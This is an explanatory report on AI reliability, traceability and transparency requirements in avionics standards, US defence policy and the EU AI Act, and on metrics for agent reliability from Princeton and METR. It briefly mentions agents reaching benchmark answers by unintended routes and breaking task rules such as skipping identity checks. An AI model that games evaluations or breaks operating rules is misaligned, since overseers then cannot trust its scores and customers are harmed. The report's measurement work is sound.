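# Reliability, traceability and transparency requirements for advanced AI, and where current development practice conflicts with them

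## The requirements, and how advanced AI is built

Governments, standards bodies and buyers set reliability, traceability and transparency requirements so that people can depend on an AI system and find out why it behaved as it did. Reliability is the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under stated conditions. Traceability is the ability to follow a system's behaviour back to its data, training decisions, version, inputs and the people responsible. Transparency can refer to what a developer tells outsiders about a system or to how well anyone can understand the computation inside it. Lawmakers and defence officials have often also demanded that systems operate equitably, meaning that errors and harms do not fall unfairly on some groups of people.

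Engineers met most of these requirements long before modern AI, in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants whose software people wrote line by line. Today's most capable AI systems are foundation models, which are large neural networks that a developer trains on broad data and customers use for many tasks. Nobody writes these networks line by line, and this causes much of the conflict between the requirements and current practice.

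### Requirements tracing in avionics

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept the standard DO-178C as a way for manufacturers to show that airborne software is fit to fly. Developers begin with high-level requirements, for example that the software shall warn the crew when airspeed drops below a limit. They then split the function into components and refine the requirements into low-level ones, which DO-178C defines as requirements "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) takes this definition as its starting point.

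The links between these documents are the "traces". A typical trace is a comment above a function that gives the number of the requirement the function serves, and an engineer usually types it in by hand. Traces are useful because the team can check them in both directions. If the team cannot trace a piece of code to any requirement, the code may be unnecessary, or it may add behaviour that nobody asked for. If a requirement leads to no code, somebody probably forgot to implement it.

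Finally, the team writes tests from the requirements and measures which parts of the code they exercise. The team must explain any code that no test reaches. At Level A, the strictest level, which covers software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

Aravantinos and Diehl describe a trace, which proves nothing by itself, as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, since it makes people think about why a piece of code is there and gives an assessor somewhere to look. DO-178C also does not prescribe the order of work. A team may write code first, go back to the requirements and start again, as long as it can justify the final state as coherent. The trial and error that AI developers rely on is therefore not in itself the obstacle.

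### How developers make a foundation model

A developer starts by gathering web pages, books, computer code, transcripts, licensed archives and, often, text that other models have produced. Software removes duplicates and junk, then splits the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A large model trains on trillions of tokens.

Engineers also write the architecture, a fairly short program in ordinary code that specifies which multiplications and additions turn an input into an output. The numbers the program multiplies by are called weights. A frontier model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and they start out random.

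Pretraining gives them useful values. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A loss function, a formula that measures how wrong the model was, then scores the guess. For language models the usual loss is L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If p was 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; if p was 0.5, it is about 0.69. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

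new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂weight)

Here η is a step size that the engineers choose. The program repeats this update over enormous batches of text for weeks or months, and no person ever decides the value of any particular weight.

The resulting model predicts text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, which follows this first pass over broad data, shapes how it answers and acts. People write example answers or choose the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a program or another model scores the attempt, for example by checking whether code passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers often write long documents describing how they want the model to behave. These are the closest thing in the development process to high-level requirements, but they affect the weights only indirectly, through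 examples and scores.

The developer then evaluates the model on standard test sets, and testers try to provoke harmful or mistaken behaviour. On release, customers use the model through an online service or download its weights. The developer or the customer then adds instructions, filters and tools around it. A model with tools and permission to take a series of actions is an agent. Updates follow quickly, as further post-training, changes to the surrounding instructions or, every few months, a new model.

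### Why no weight answers to a written requirement

Aravantinos and Diehl went through the DO-178C documents one by one and asked what plays the same role when the software is a neural network. High-level requirements can still be written. For example, a carmaker can specify that a function shall recognise obstacles in an urban setting. The low-level requirements and the software architecture, which in DO-178C divides a function into components, generally have no counterpart. Better record-keeping would not supply them, because engineers use neural networks for functions they have tried and failed to break into steps precise enough to code. In computer vision, networks outperformed decades of human engineering by learning better decompositions of their own.

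The inputs that the training software needs to produce a network replace the missing documents. These are the training data, the network's architecture and the learning configuration, which includes the loss function, step size, random seeds and software versions. The source code now consists of code that people wrote and weights that training generated. There are no low-level tests, because there are no low-level requirements to test. Developers can still run high-level tests, but nobody can expect a network to pass all of them.

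Tracing the data instead of the code is difficult because a requirement such as "urban setting" applies to every picture in the data set, so linking each picture to it does not justify any particular picture. Aravantinos and Diehl propose an intermediate document, a "domain coverage model", which divides the setting into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts and links each picture to the relevant part. This is sensible for a pedestrian detector, but their paper covers only networks that learn from labelled examples. They also assume that the data set never changes, which they admit is untrue of most real driving projects.

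A foundation model is much further from these conditions. Its pretraining data has no task labels, and its developer cannot list the tasks in advance because customers will invent most of them. The model uses the same weights to translate a contract and to write a database query. An engineer who deletes a function from flight software can look up which requirement it implemented, but no such record exists for a model's weights, so an engineer who sets one to zero can only rerun the tests and see what changed.

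A team could still trace the ordinary software in an AI product much as an avionics team would. This includes the code that checks an agent's permissions, filters its inputs or records its actions. Researchers can also sometimes locate parts of a network that respond to a recognisable concept. But they find those parts by experiment after training, so the result is not a design record explaining why each part is there.

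### Where the requirements come from

An influential early statement came from the US military. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a 2019 proposal from a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended that the department's AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Board had spent 15 months on the work, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, and the department adopted the five words in February 2020. Their official meanings run as follows:

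- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how the department develops and operates it, with methods, data sources and design documents that an auditor can examine.
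- **Reliable:** each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- **Governable:** the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that misbehaves.

The department kept the Board's five words but loosened some of what stood behind them. The Board wanted people to answer for the "outcomes" of AI as well as its use, and that word is gone. The Board wanted to "avoid" unintended bias that would harm people; the adopted text has "minimize". Under "reliable", effectiveness replaced robustness. The choice of "equitable" over the more usual "fair" was the Board's own, and its explanation is disarmingly frank: the department holds that fights should not be fair. (The Pentagon turned against "equitable AI" in 2026.)

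These principles bind the department and its personnel. The Department of Defense (2021) confirmed that they cover all its AI, of any scale, for both warfighting and business. A company that sells to the department is bound by them only as far as officials write them into its contracts.

"Reliable" is the principle that fits foundation models worst. It presupposes a stated set of users, tasks, inputs, tools and conditions for which reliability is claimed, which engineers might call an operating envelope. The Defense Innovation Board warned early on that traditional testing is insufficient for some machine-learning systems, partly because their domain of use can be hard to define. This warning was mainly about systems that keep learning after deployment, but a general assistant that accepts any typed request has the same problem even when its weights never change.

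### The 2026 national security memorandum

On June 5, 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. It orders national security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines each term:

| Term | Definition in NSPM-11 |
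|---|---|
| Reliability | The ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" |
| Robustness | The ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions" |
| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives |
| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed |

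The robustness requirement goes beyond the 2020 principles, which required the department to test a system only within its defined uses. The steerability requirement is also unusual, because it concerns what happens inside the system, while most official texts cover only its outputs. The memorandum contains no traceability requirement and no counterpart to "equitable", apart from a ban on embedding ideological bias.

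NSPM-11 binds the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name), the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems. It gives outsiders no right to sue. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. Those policies also call for the most advanced models "without delay", so the agencies that have to assure a model must also move quickly.

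Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, calls the new standard "precise" in his half of *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a commentary he wrote with Horowitz. The standard is precise about which qualities matter but much less so about how much of each an agency needs, since "as required", "given conditions", "a level of performance" and "as needed" all leave details to be specified. Nguyen adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard testing methods for review, with publication only "where appropriate".

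### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a law that binds private companies directly and carries penalties. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which come in two kinds. The first is AI that is a safety component of a product the EU already regulates, such as a medical device or lift, or is itself such a product. The second is AI for certain listed sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Articles 10 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk systems. The provider, which is the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must ensure that it meets them.

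| Article | What the provider must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | Use training and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors; examine it for bias | How representative is sufficient |
| 11, documentation | Write a technical file before sale and keep it current | How deep the file must go |
| 12, logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life | Which events matter, for most uses |
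| 13, information for users | Supply instructions on purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks | How much a user needs in order to interpret an output |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it | How closely that person must watch |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each and declare the accuracy figures | The level |

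A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, including foundation models. Articles 10 to 15 apply when somebody puts such a model to a high-risk use, and a model's power alone does not make it high-risk. If a small firm builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of another company's model, the firm becomes the provider. On a plain reading, it is then responsible for the quality of training data that it has probably never seen. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing what information will pass between them, but this helps only if the larger company is willing to share enough of it.

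The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. A model that is subject to Article 15 in a hospital can therefore be exempt from the entire Act in an army headquarters.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" of July 8, postponed them. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, they will now start on December 2, 2027 for the list of sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

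Missing standards were one reason for the delay. Harmonised standards are supposed to add technical detail to the Act's broad phrases, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard to appear was EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as a milestone. It took legal effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

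EN 18286 is a limited milestone because it covers only how a company organises its quality management, which supports Article 17 of the Act, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). The European Parliament reports that the other standards were still in development in late October, so Articles 10 to 15 had no harmonised standard. The Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. It points companies to a code of practice instead, which carries no presumption of compliance. The drafting process has also drawn complaints, and in November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are written.

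### How reliable is reliable enough

The 2020 principles and NSPM-11 specify no error rate, failure rate or minimum score. The AI Act does set numbers for record-keeping and human review. A provider must keep logs for at least six months and the technical file for ten years, and at least two people must confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. But the Act sets no numerical limit on how often a system may be wrong, and requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

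There are decent reasons for this vagueness. A tool that sorts invoices and a tool that reads chest scans should not have to meet the same error rate, and legislators who wrote a rate into law would have to revise it whenever the technology changed. American diplomats made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in a 2016 statement, which the Defense Innovation Board reprints. They defended the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" on the grounds that no single level suits every system and every use.

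Aviation regulators account for that variety and still set numerical targets, which manufacturers know before they design anything. Regulators ask that a failure that could destroy an airliner occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and they allow less severe failures to occur more often. The more severe the failure, the stricter the level of DO-178C the software must meet.

With AI, the people closest to the product choose the target. Under the Act, the provider picks a level of accuracy, measures it and declares it in the instructions, though an authority may later disagree. Under NSPM-11, agency heads and commanders decide. All of them have an interest in putting the system into service, and no harmonised standard or published threshold gives them a figure to use. A team that has not set a target in advance cannot work out how many tests it needs, and it will be tempted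 to call whatever score the model achieved appropriate.

### Disclosure and interpretability

Official texts use "transparency" loosely, blurring the difference between disclosure and interpretability. That difference matters for compliance, and either can exist without the other. Disclosure is what a developer tells users, regulators or the public about a system, including its data sources, test results, known faults and changes. Interpretability is how well people can understand the internal computation that produced an output.

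The Defense Innovation Board recounts a court case over an automated tool that people could have understood if it had been disclosed. Idaho used the tool to allocate disability benefits under its Medicaid programme, and the people whose benefits it set could not see the formula. In 2016 a judge ruled that the scheme arbitrarily deprived them of property. Once people could examine the tool, they found flawed data, statistical errors and disproportionate results for different populations. The Board is not sure that the tool was AI; it may have been a plain formula. Open-weight models have the opposite problem, because anyone can download every number in the network but no one can tell from those numbers why the model gave a particular answer.

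In practice, most of the requirements are about disclosure. The "traceable" principle refers to understanding, but disclosing methods, data sources and design documents would do much to satisfy it. Article 13 of the AI Act is meant to let users interpret a system's output, mainly by requiring that they be given instructions. The recent US state laws on frontier developers likewise cover what companies publish and report. When developers disclose too little, the causes are mostly commercial secrecy, legal caution and poor records, and a company could decide to change the first two at any time.

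Interpretability is a research problem, so a company cannot provide it just by being more open. Some duties still depend on it. Under Article 14, the person who oversees a high-risk system is supposed to understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. With a large neural network, that person has to rely on past test results and on how the output looks, and a confident wrong answer can look much like a right one.

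## How reliability is measured

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence.

The definition of failure has to cover how a system works as well as what it produces. Pan and colleagues count a privacy breach, an unauthorised action or invalid reasoning as a failure even if the final result is correct. An agent that detects a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person has succeeded. The definition also has to apply to the whole system, because a system can fail when no single component appears to have broken. For example, a maintenance assistant may retrieve an outdated procedure and present it as current, and a technician may then follow it.

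An AI system has to work reliably under hostile conditions and expected changes in context, as well as in normal use. Evidence of reliability comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it is no longer valid once the operating conditions change significantly.

Failure counts also need to be reported with the amount of use they cover. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox recorded 479 "disengagements" (moments when a test car left autonomous mode) on Californian roads. Pan and colleagues found that the four companies rank differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile. Similarly, readers can't work out an AI system's failure rate if its developer publishes the number of incidents but not the number of tasks attempted.

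### What an average score leaves out

Most agent benchmarks run an agent once on each task and report the percentage it solved. A reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a range of operating conditions and supporting evidence, and this average supplies none of them. Benchmarks use an answer key instead of a definition of failure, and usually give the same zero to a badly formatted answer and a deleted database. They test each task in one wording and with working tools, a very narrow set of conditions that seldom matches the buyer's. A single run also can't show whether the agent can solve a task consistently or succeeded by chance.

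Two agents can each average 90% on 100 tasks in different ways. A steady agent solves the same 90 tasks in every run and always fails the other ten, while an erratic agent has an independent 90% chance of solving each task in each run. Researchers tell them apart by repeating the runs and measuring pass^k, the share of tasks an agent solves in all of k runs, and pass@k, the share it solves in at least one.

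| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Solved at least once in eight runs (pass@8) | 90% | almost 100% |
| Solved in all eight runs (pass^8) | 90% | 43% |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. Buyers can't choose between the two agents from the average alone. An airline would probably prefer the steady agent, because its staff can find the ten bad tasks and handle them. A programmer with good automated tests might prefer the erratic one, since a few retries will solve nearly every task and the tests will catch the failures.

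### Twelve metrics for agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) is the most systematic attempt to replace the single average. The Princeton team surveyed how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher being better.

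| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether the agent uses the same kinds of action each time |
| | Action order | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady its cost, time and tool use are |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy kept when tools time out or return errors |
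| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats and field names change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these in one number |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
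| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when it does break one |

Rabanser and colleagues do not present this as a full definition of reliability. Engineers traditionally express reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period. Calculating that probability for an agent requires settling what counts as a failure, which requests will arrive and under what conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think the field has not agreed on any of these. Their metrics allow comparisons between agents on a common set of tasks, but a buyer who wants a failure rate for a particular use still has to do the work that Pan and colleagues describe.

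#### Consistency

The formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task t. A task that the agent solves five times out of five contributes 1, four out of five contributes 0.36, and three out of five only 0.04. The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent's true score is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, although with only five runs per task it would average about 0.71, because a short run of luck looks like certainty.

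Squaring gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success, so an agent that fails every task every time also gets a perfect 1. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, the least accurate of 15 agents solves only 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80. The metric is therefore meaningful only alongside an accuracy figure. Pass^k avoids this problem because consistent failure scores zero, but it combines ability and consistency in one number.

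An early version of the formula also mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, whether the agent had solved it in one of five attempts or four. Consistency scores quoted from the preprint are therefore too low. Readers spotted the error, and the team corrected it in the final paper.

The other consistency metrics measure how the agent reached its result. An agent might use 1,000 tokens and three tool calls on a request one day and 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on the same request the next, which makes budgeting hard. If the order of actions varies between runs, the agent is harder to audit even when every run succeeds. Variety is an advantage in tasks such as brainstorming, and Rabanser and colleagues let users drop the action metrics for those tasks.

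#### Robustness

Each robustness metric divides the agent's accuracy under some disturbance by its normal accuracy and caps the result at 1. An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% when they are reworded scores 0.9. Like consistency, robustness does not measure how good the agent normally is, so an agent that does equally badly in both conditions scores 1.

#### Predictability

To measure calibration, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, then sort the tasks into bins by confidence. The calibration error is

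Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in a bin and N the total. Suppose a coding agent reviews 100 changes. It is 90% confident in 60 of its reviews but right in only 33 of them, or 55%. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and right in 24, which is exactly 60%. The error is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.21, and the calibration score is 1 minus that, or 0.79.

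An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination, and is the only measure of predictability used in the overall reliability score.

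#### Safety

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how bad the violations are:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with a violation. A task's severity is that of its worst violation, scored as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rules for a customer-service agent include checking the caller's identity and refunding the right amount. An agent can break a rule and still complete the task, for example by skipping the identity check for a caller who turns out to be the account holder.

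Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out of this average and treat it as a separate constraint that an agent must satisfy, because the worst harm occurs in rare events, which an average hides. For example, an agent that causes the worst category of harm in 1% of tasks has a safety score of 0.99. If safety counted for a quarter of the total, those failures would lower the agent's overall score by 0.0025 points.

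The safety score has a milder form of the same weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, since 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and few buyers would consider the two agents equally safe. Anyone using the score should look at compliance and severity separately, and preferably at the individual violations too.

### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The GAIA set they chose has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent serves simulated airline customers and changes bookings in a database. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

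Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set randomness to zero where the provider allowed it, although outputs still vary at fixed settings. The team then reran the tasks under several disturbances. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each request, imitating the typos and abbreviations of real users. One program injected timeouts and other faults into tool calls with 20% probability, and another changed field names and date formats. GPT-4o also judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

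The main finding is that overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. The gains on τ-bench were moderate and those on GAIA barely visible. The details are more varied:

- **Calibration improved clearly**, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination did not follow, and on GAIA some of the newest models got worse. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54.
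- **Violations became rarer.** Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind in every model.
- **Outcome consistency stayed weak.** Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but changed the order, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so.
- **Paraphrases still caused trouble**, more on GAIA than on τ-bench, where the small set of possible actions limits the damage from a misreading.

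The predictability results matter to anyone who plans to let an agent handle easy cases and send doubtful ones to a person. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying their failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

Scores also depend heavily on the tasks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, so a single reliability score for a model means rather little without the tasks it was measured on.

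The finding that agents cope almost perfectly with faults needs caution, because the test was gentle. In the published pseudocode, the fault injector itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about one time in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105), so an agent would meet an actual error in only about 2% of its calls. The team acknowledges that its disturbances cover only a small part of what happens in real use. It also tested only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark.

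The headline finding partly reflects how the index works. The 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. Weak agents start with a high score because they fail consistently and have little accuracy to lose when conditions change. As models improve, consistent failures turn into consistent successes, and the consistency score hardly moves. The most accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.85, which implies that it solved more than half of the tasks in all five runs, averaged over the two benchmarks. The least accurate agent can have done so on at most a sixth. Measured by the share of tasks a user can count on an agent to finish, progress was much larger than the index suggests. The weak discrimination scores are a more serious warning, because consistent failure does not inflate them.

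The study also does not cover the newest models. In late November 2026 the dashboard still covered the same 15 models. It lacked Claude Opus 4.8, which the team had not yet had a chance to test, and the later Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The final version added four models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but those two were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. For the same version, the team closed three routes by which agents could reach GAIA's answers and fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task with an Excel file.

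Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports a separate test of 18 models. GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, solved 52% of routine business tasks in all five runs. The strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, solved 33%. Toloka sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such gaps. Under Toloka's most generous scoring, GPT-5.5 reaches only about 60%, which suggests that most of the shortfall comes from tasks the model could not do at all.

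### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how difficult a task can be before an agent's success rate falls to a given level. It defines difficulty by the time a human expert needs. For most tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

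P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out, a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

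The 50% horizon is much longer than the 80% horizon. METR's 2025 figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, tdo, 2025). For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's first estimate in February 2026 was 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its method, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) then gave the 50% figure as about 12 hours.

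METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The curve can still give a rough estimate. GPT-5's two figures imply that b is about 0.8, and extending the curve to 99% gives a task length of roughly half a minute. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but it shows that a two-hour horizon does not make it safe to leave two-hour tasks unsupervised.

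A time horizon improves on plain accuracy because it ties a success rate to a stated task difficulty, but it does not show whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The latest horizon estimates are also very imprecise. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The suite has few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had to estimate how long humans take instead of measuring it. In May 2026 METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

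Outside analysts have found further problems with the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which they double changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The trend is thus more trustworthy than any single figure, but a buyer needs the single figure.

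METR extended the suite in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress stayed exponential on some abilities, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations, they found none of the results useful. A long horizon on tasks that software can check is therefore weak evidence of how well a model does other work.

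### Would enough capability make these measures redundant?

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways if that accuracy is below 100%. An agent that solves every task is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence, so Rabanser and colleagues accept, in that case, the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They reply that current models are far from solving every task, and they expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so that accuracy stays below 100%.

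Their own dashboard gives the objection some support, since the six most accurate agents are also the six with the highest overall reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons, offers a reason when it attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Long tasks require both. If a task has 100 steps and any slip ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only 37% of such tasks, and it needs 99.9% per step to finish 90%.

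Simple arithmetic shows how far accuracy can stand in for consistency. For a given average accuracy, the least consistent agent possible is one with the same chance of success on every task. That gives a floor:

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Lowest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 92% |

An agent with 99% accuracy succeeds on nearly every run, so its results are also consistent. At 80%, where the best agents in the Princeton study are, accuracy is a very poor guide to whether an agent will get the same result each time it repeats a task. For example, two agents on the dashboard with accuracy of about 50% have outcome consistency of 0.55 and 0.67.

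Newer models may have progressed toward the bottom row of this table, but they have not reached it on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that lead Epoch AI's general index of capability.

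High accuracy does not guarantee a minimum level of robustness or safety. A model that scores well on one wording of a task may score badly on another. If an agent fails 1% of its tasks, it may have only misnamed folders in those tasks, or it may have deleted a database in each one. It may also have broken rules in the 99% that the benchmark marked as correct. In the Princeton study, more capable models committed fewer violations, but the researchers had to measure violations separately to establish this.

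## How much testing a low failure rate takes to prove

After defining what counts as a failure and under what conditions, a buyer must still decide how many tests are enough. The Princeton study ran each task five times, which can reveal an erratic agent but is too few runs to show that an agent almost never fails.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails each test with the same probability p, whatever happened in the other tests. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising for such a bad system, so the tester can rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence. Setting the chance to exactly 5% and solving for n gives

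n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n.

One failure during the tests does not make the claim impossible, but it makes the proof longer. The tester now needs enough tests that a bad system would be unlikely to fail once or not at all:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

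| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion |

The tester should choose a column before testing starts. A tester who plans for 2,995 tests, sees a failure and then continues to 4,742 has given the system two chances to pass, so the real confidence is somewhat below 95%.

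Good systems can also fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is ten times better than a 1-in-1,000 target requires, but it has only a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. To show that a machine fails less than once in a billion hours, a team needs about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of running one machine.

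### The limits that engineers described in 1993

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, one of two classic 1993 papers on this problem, gives the example of a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure is too few for a decent estimate.

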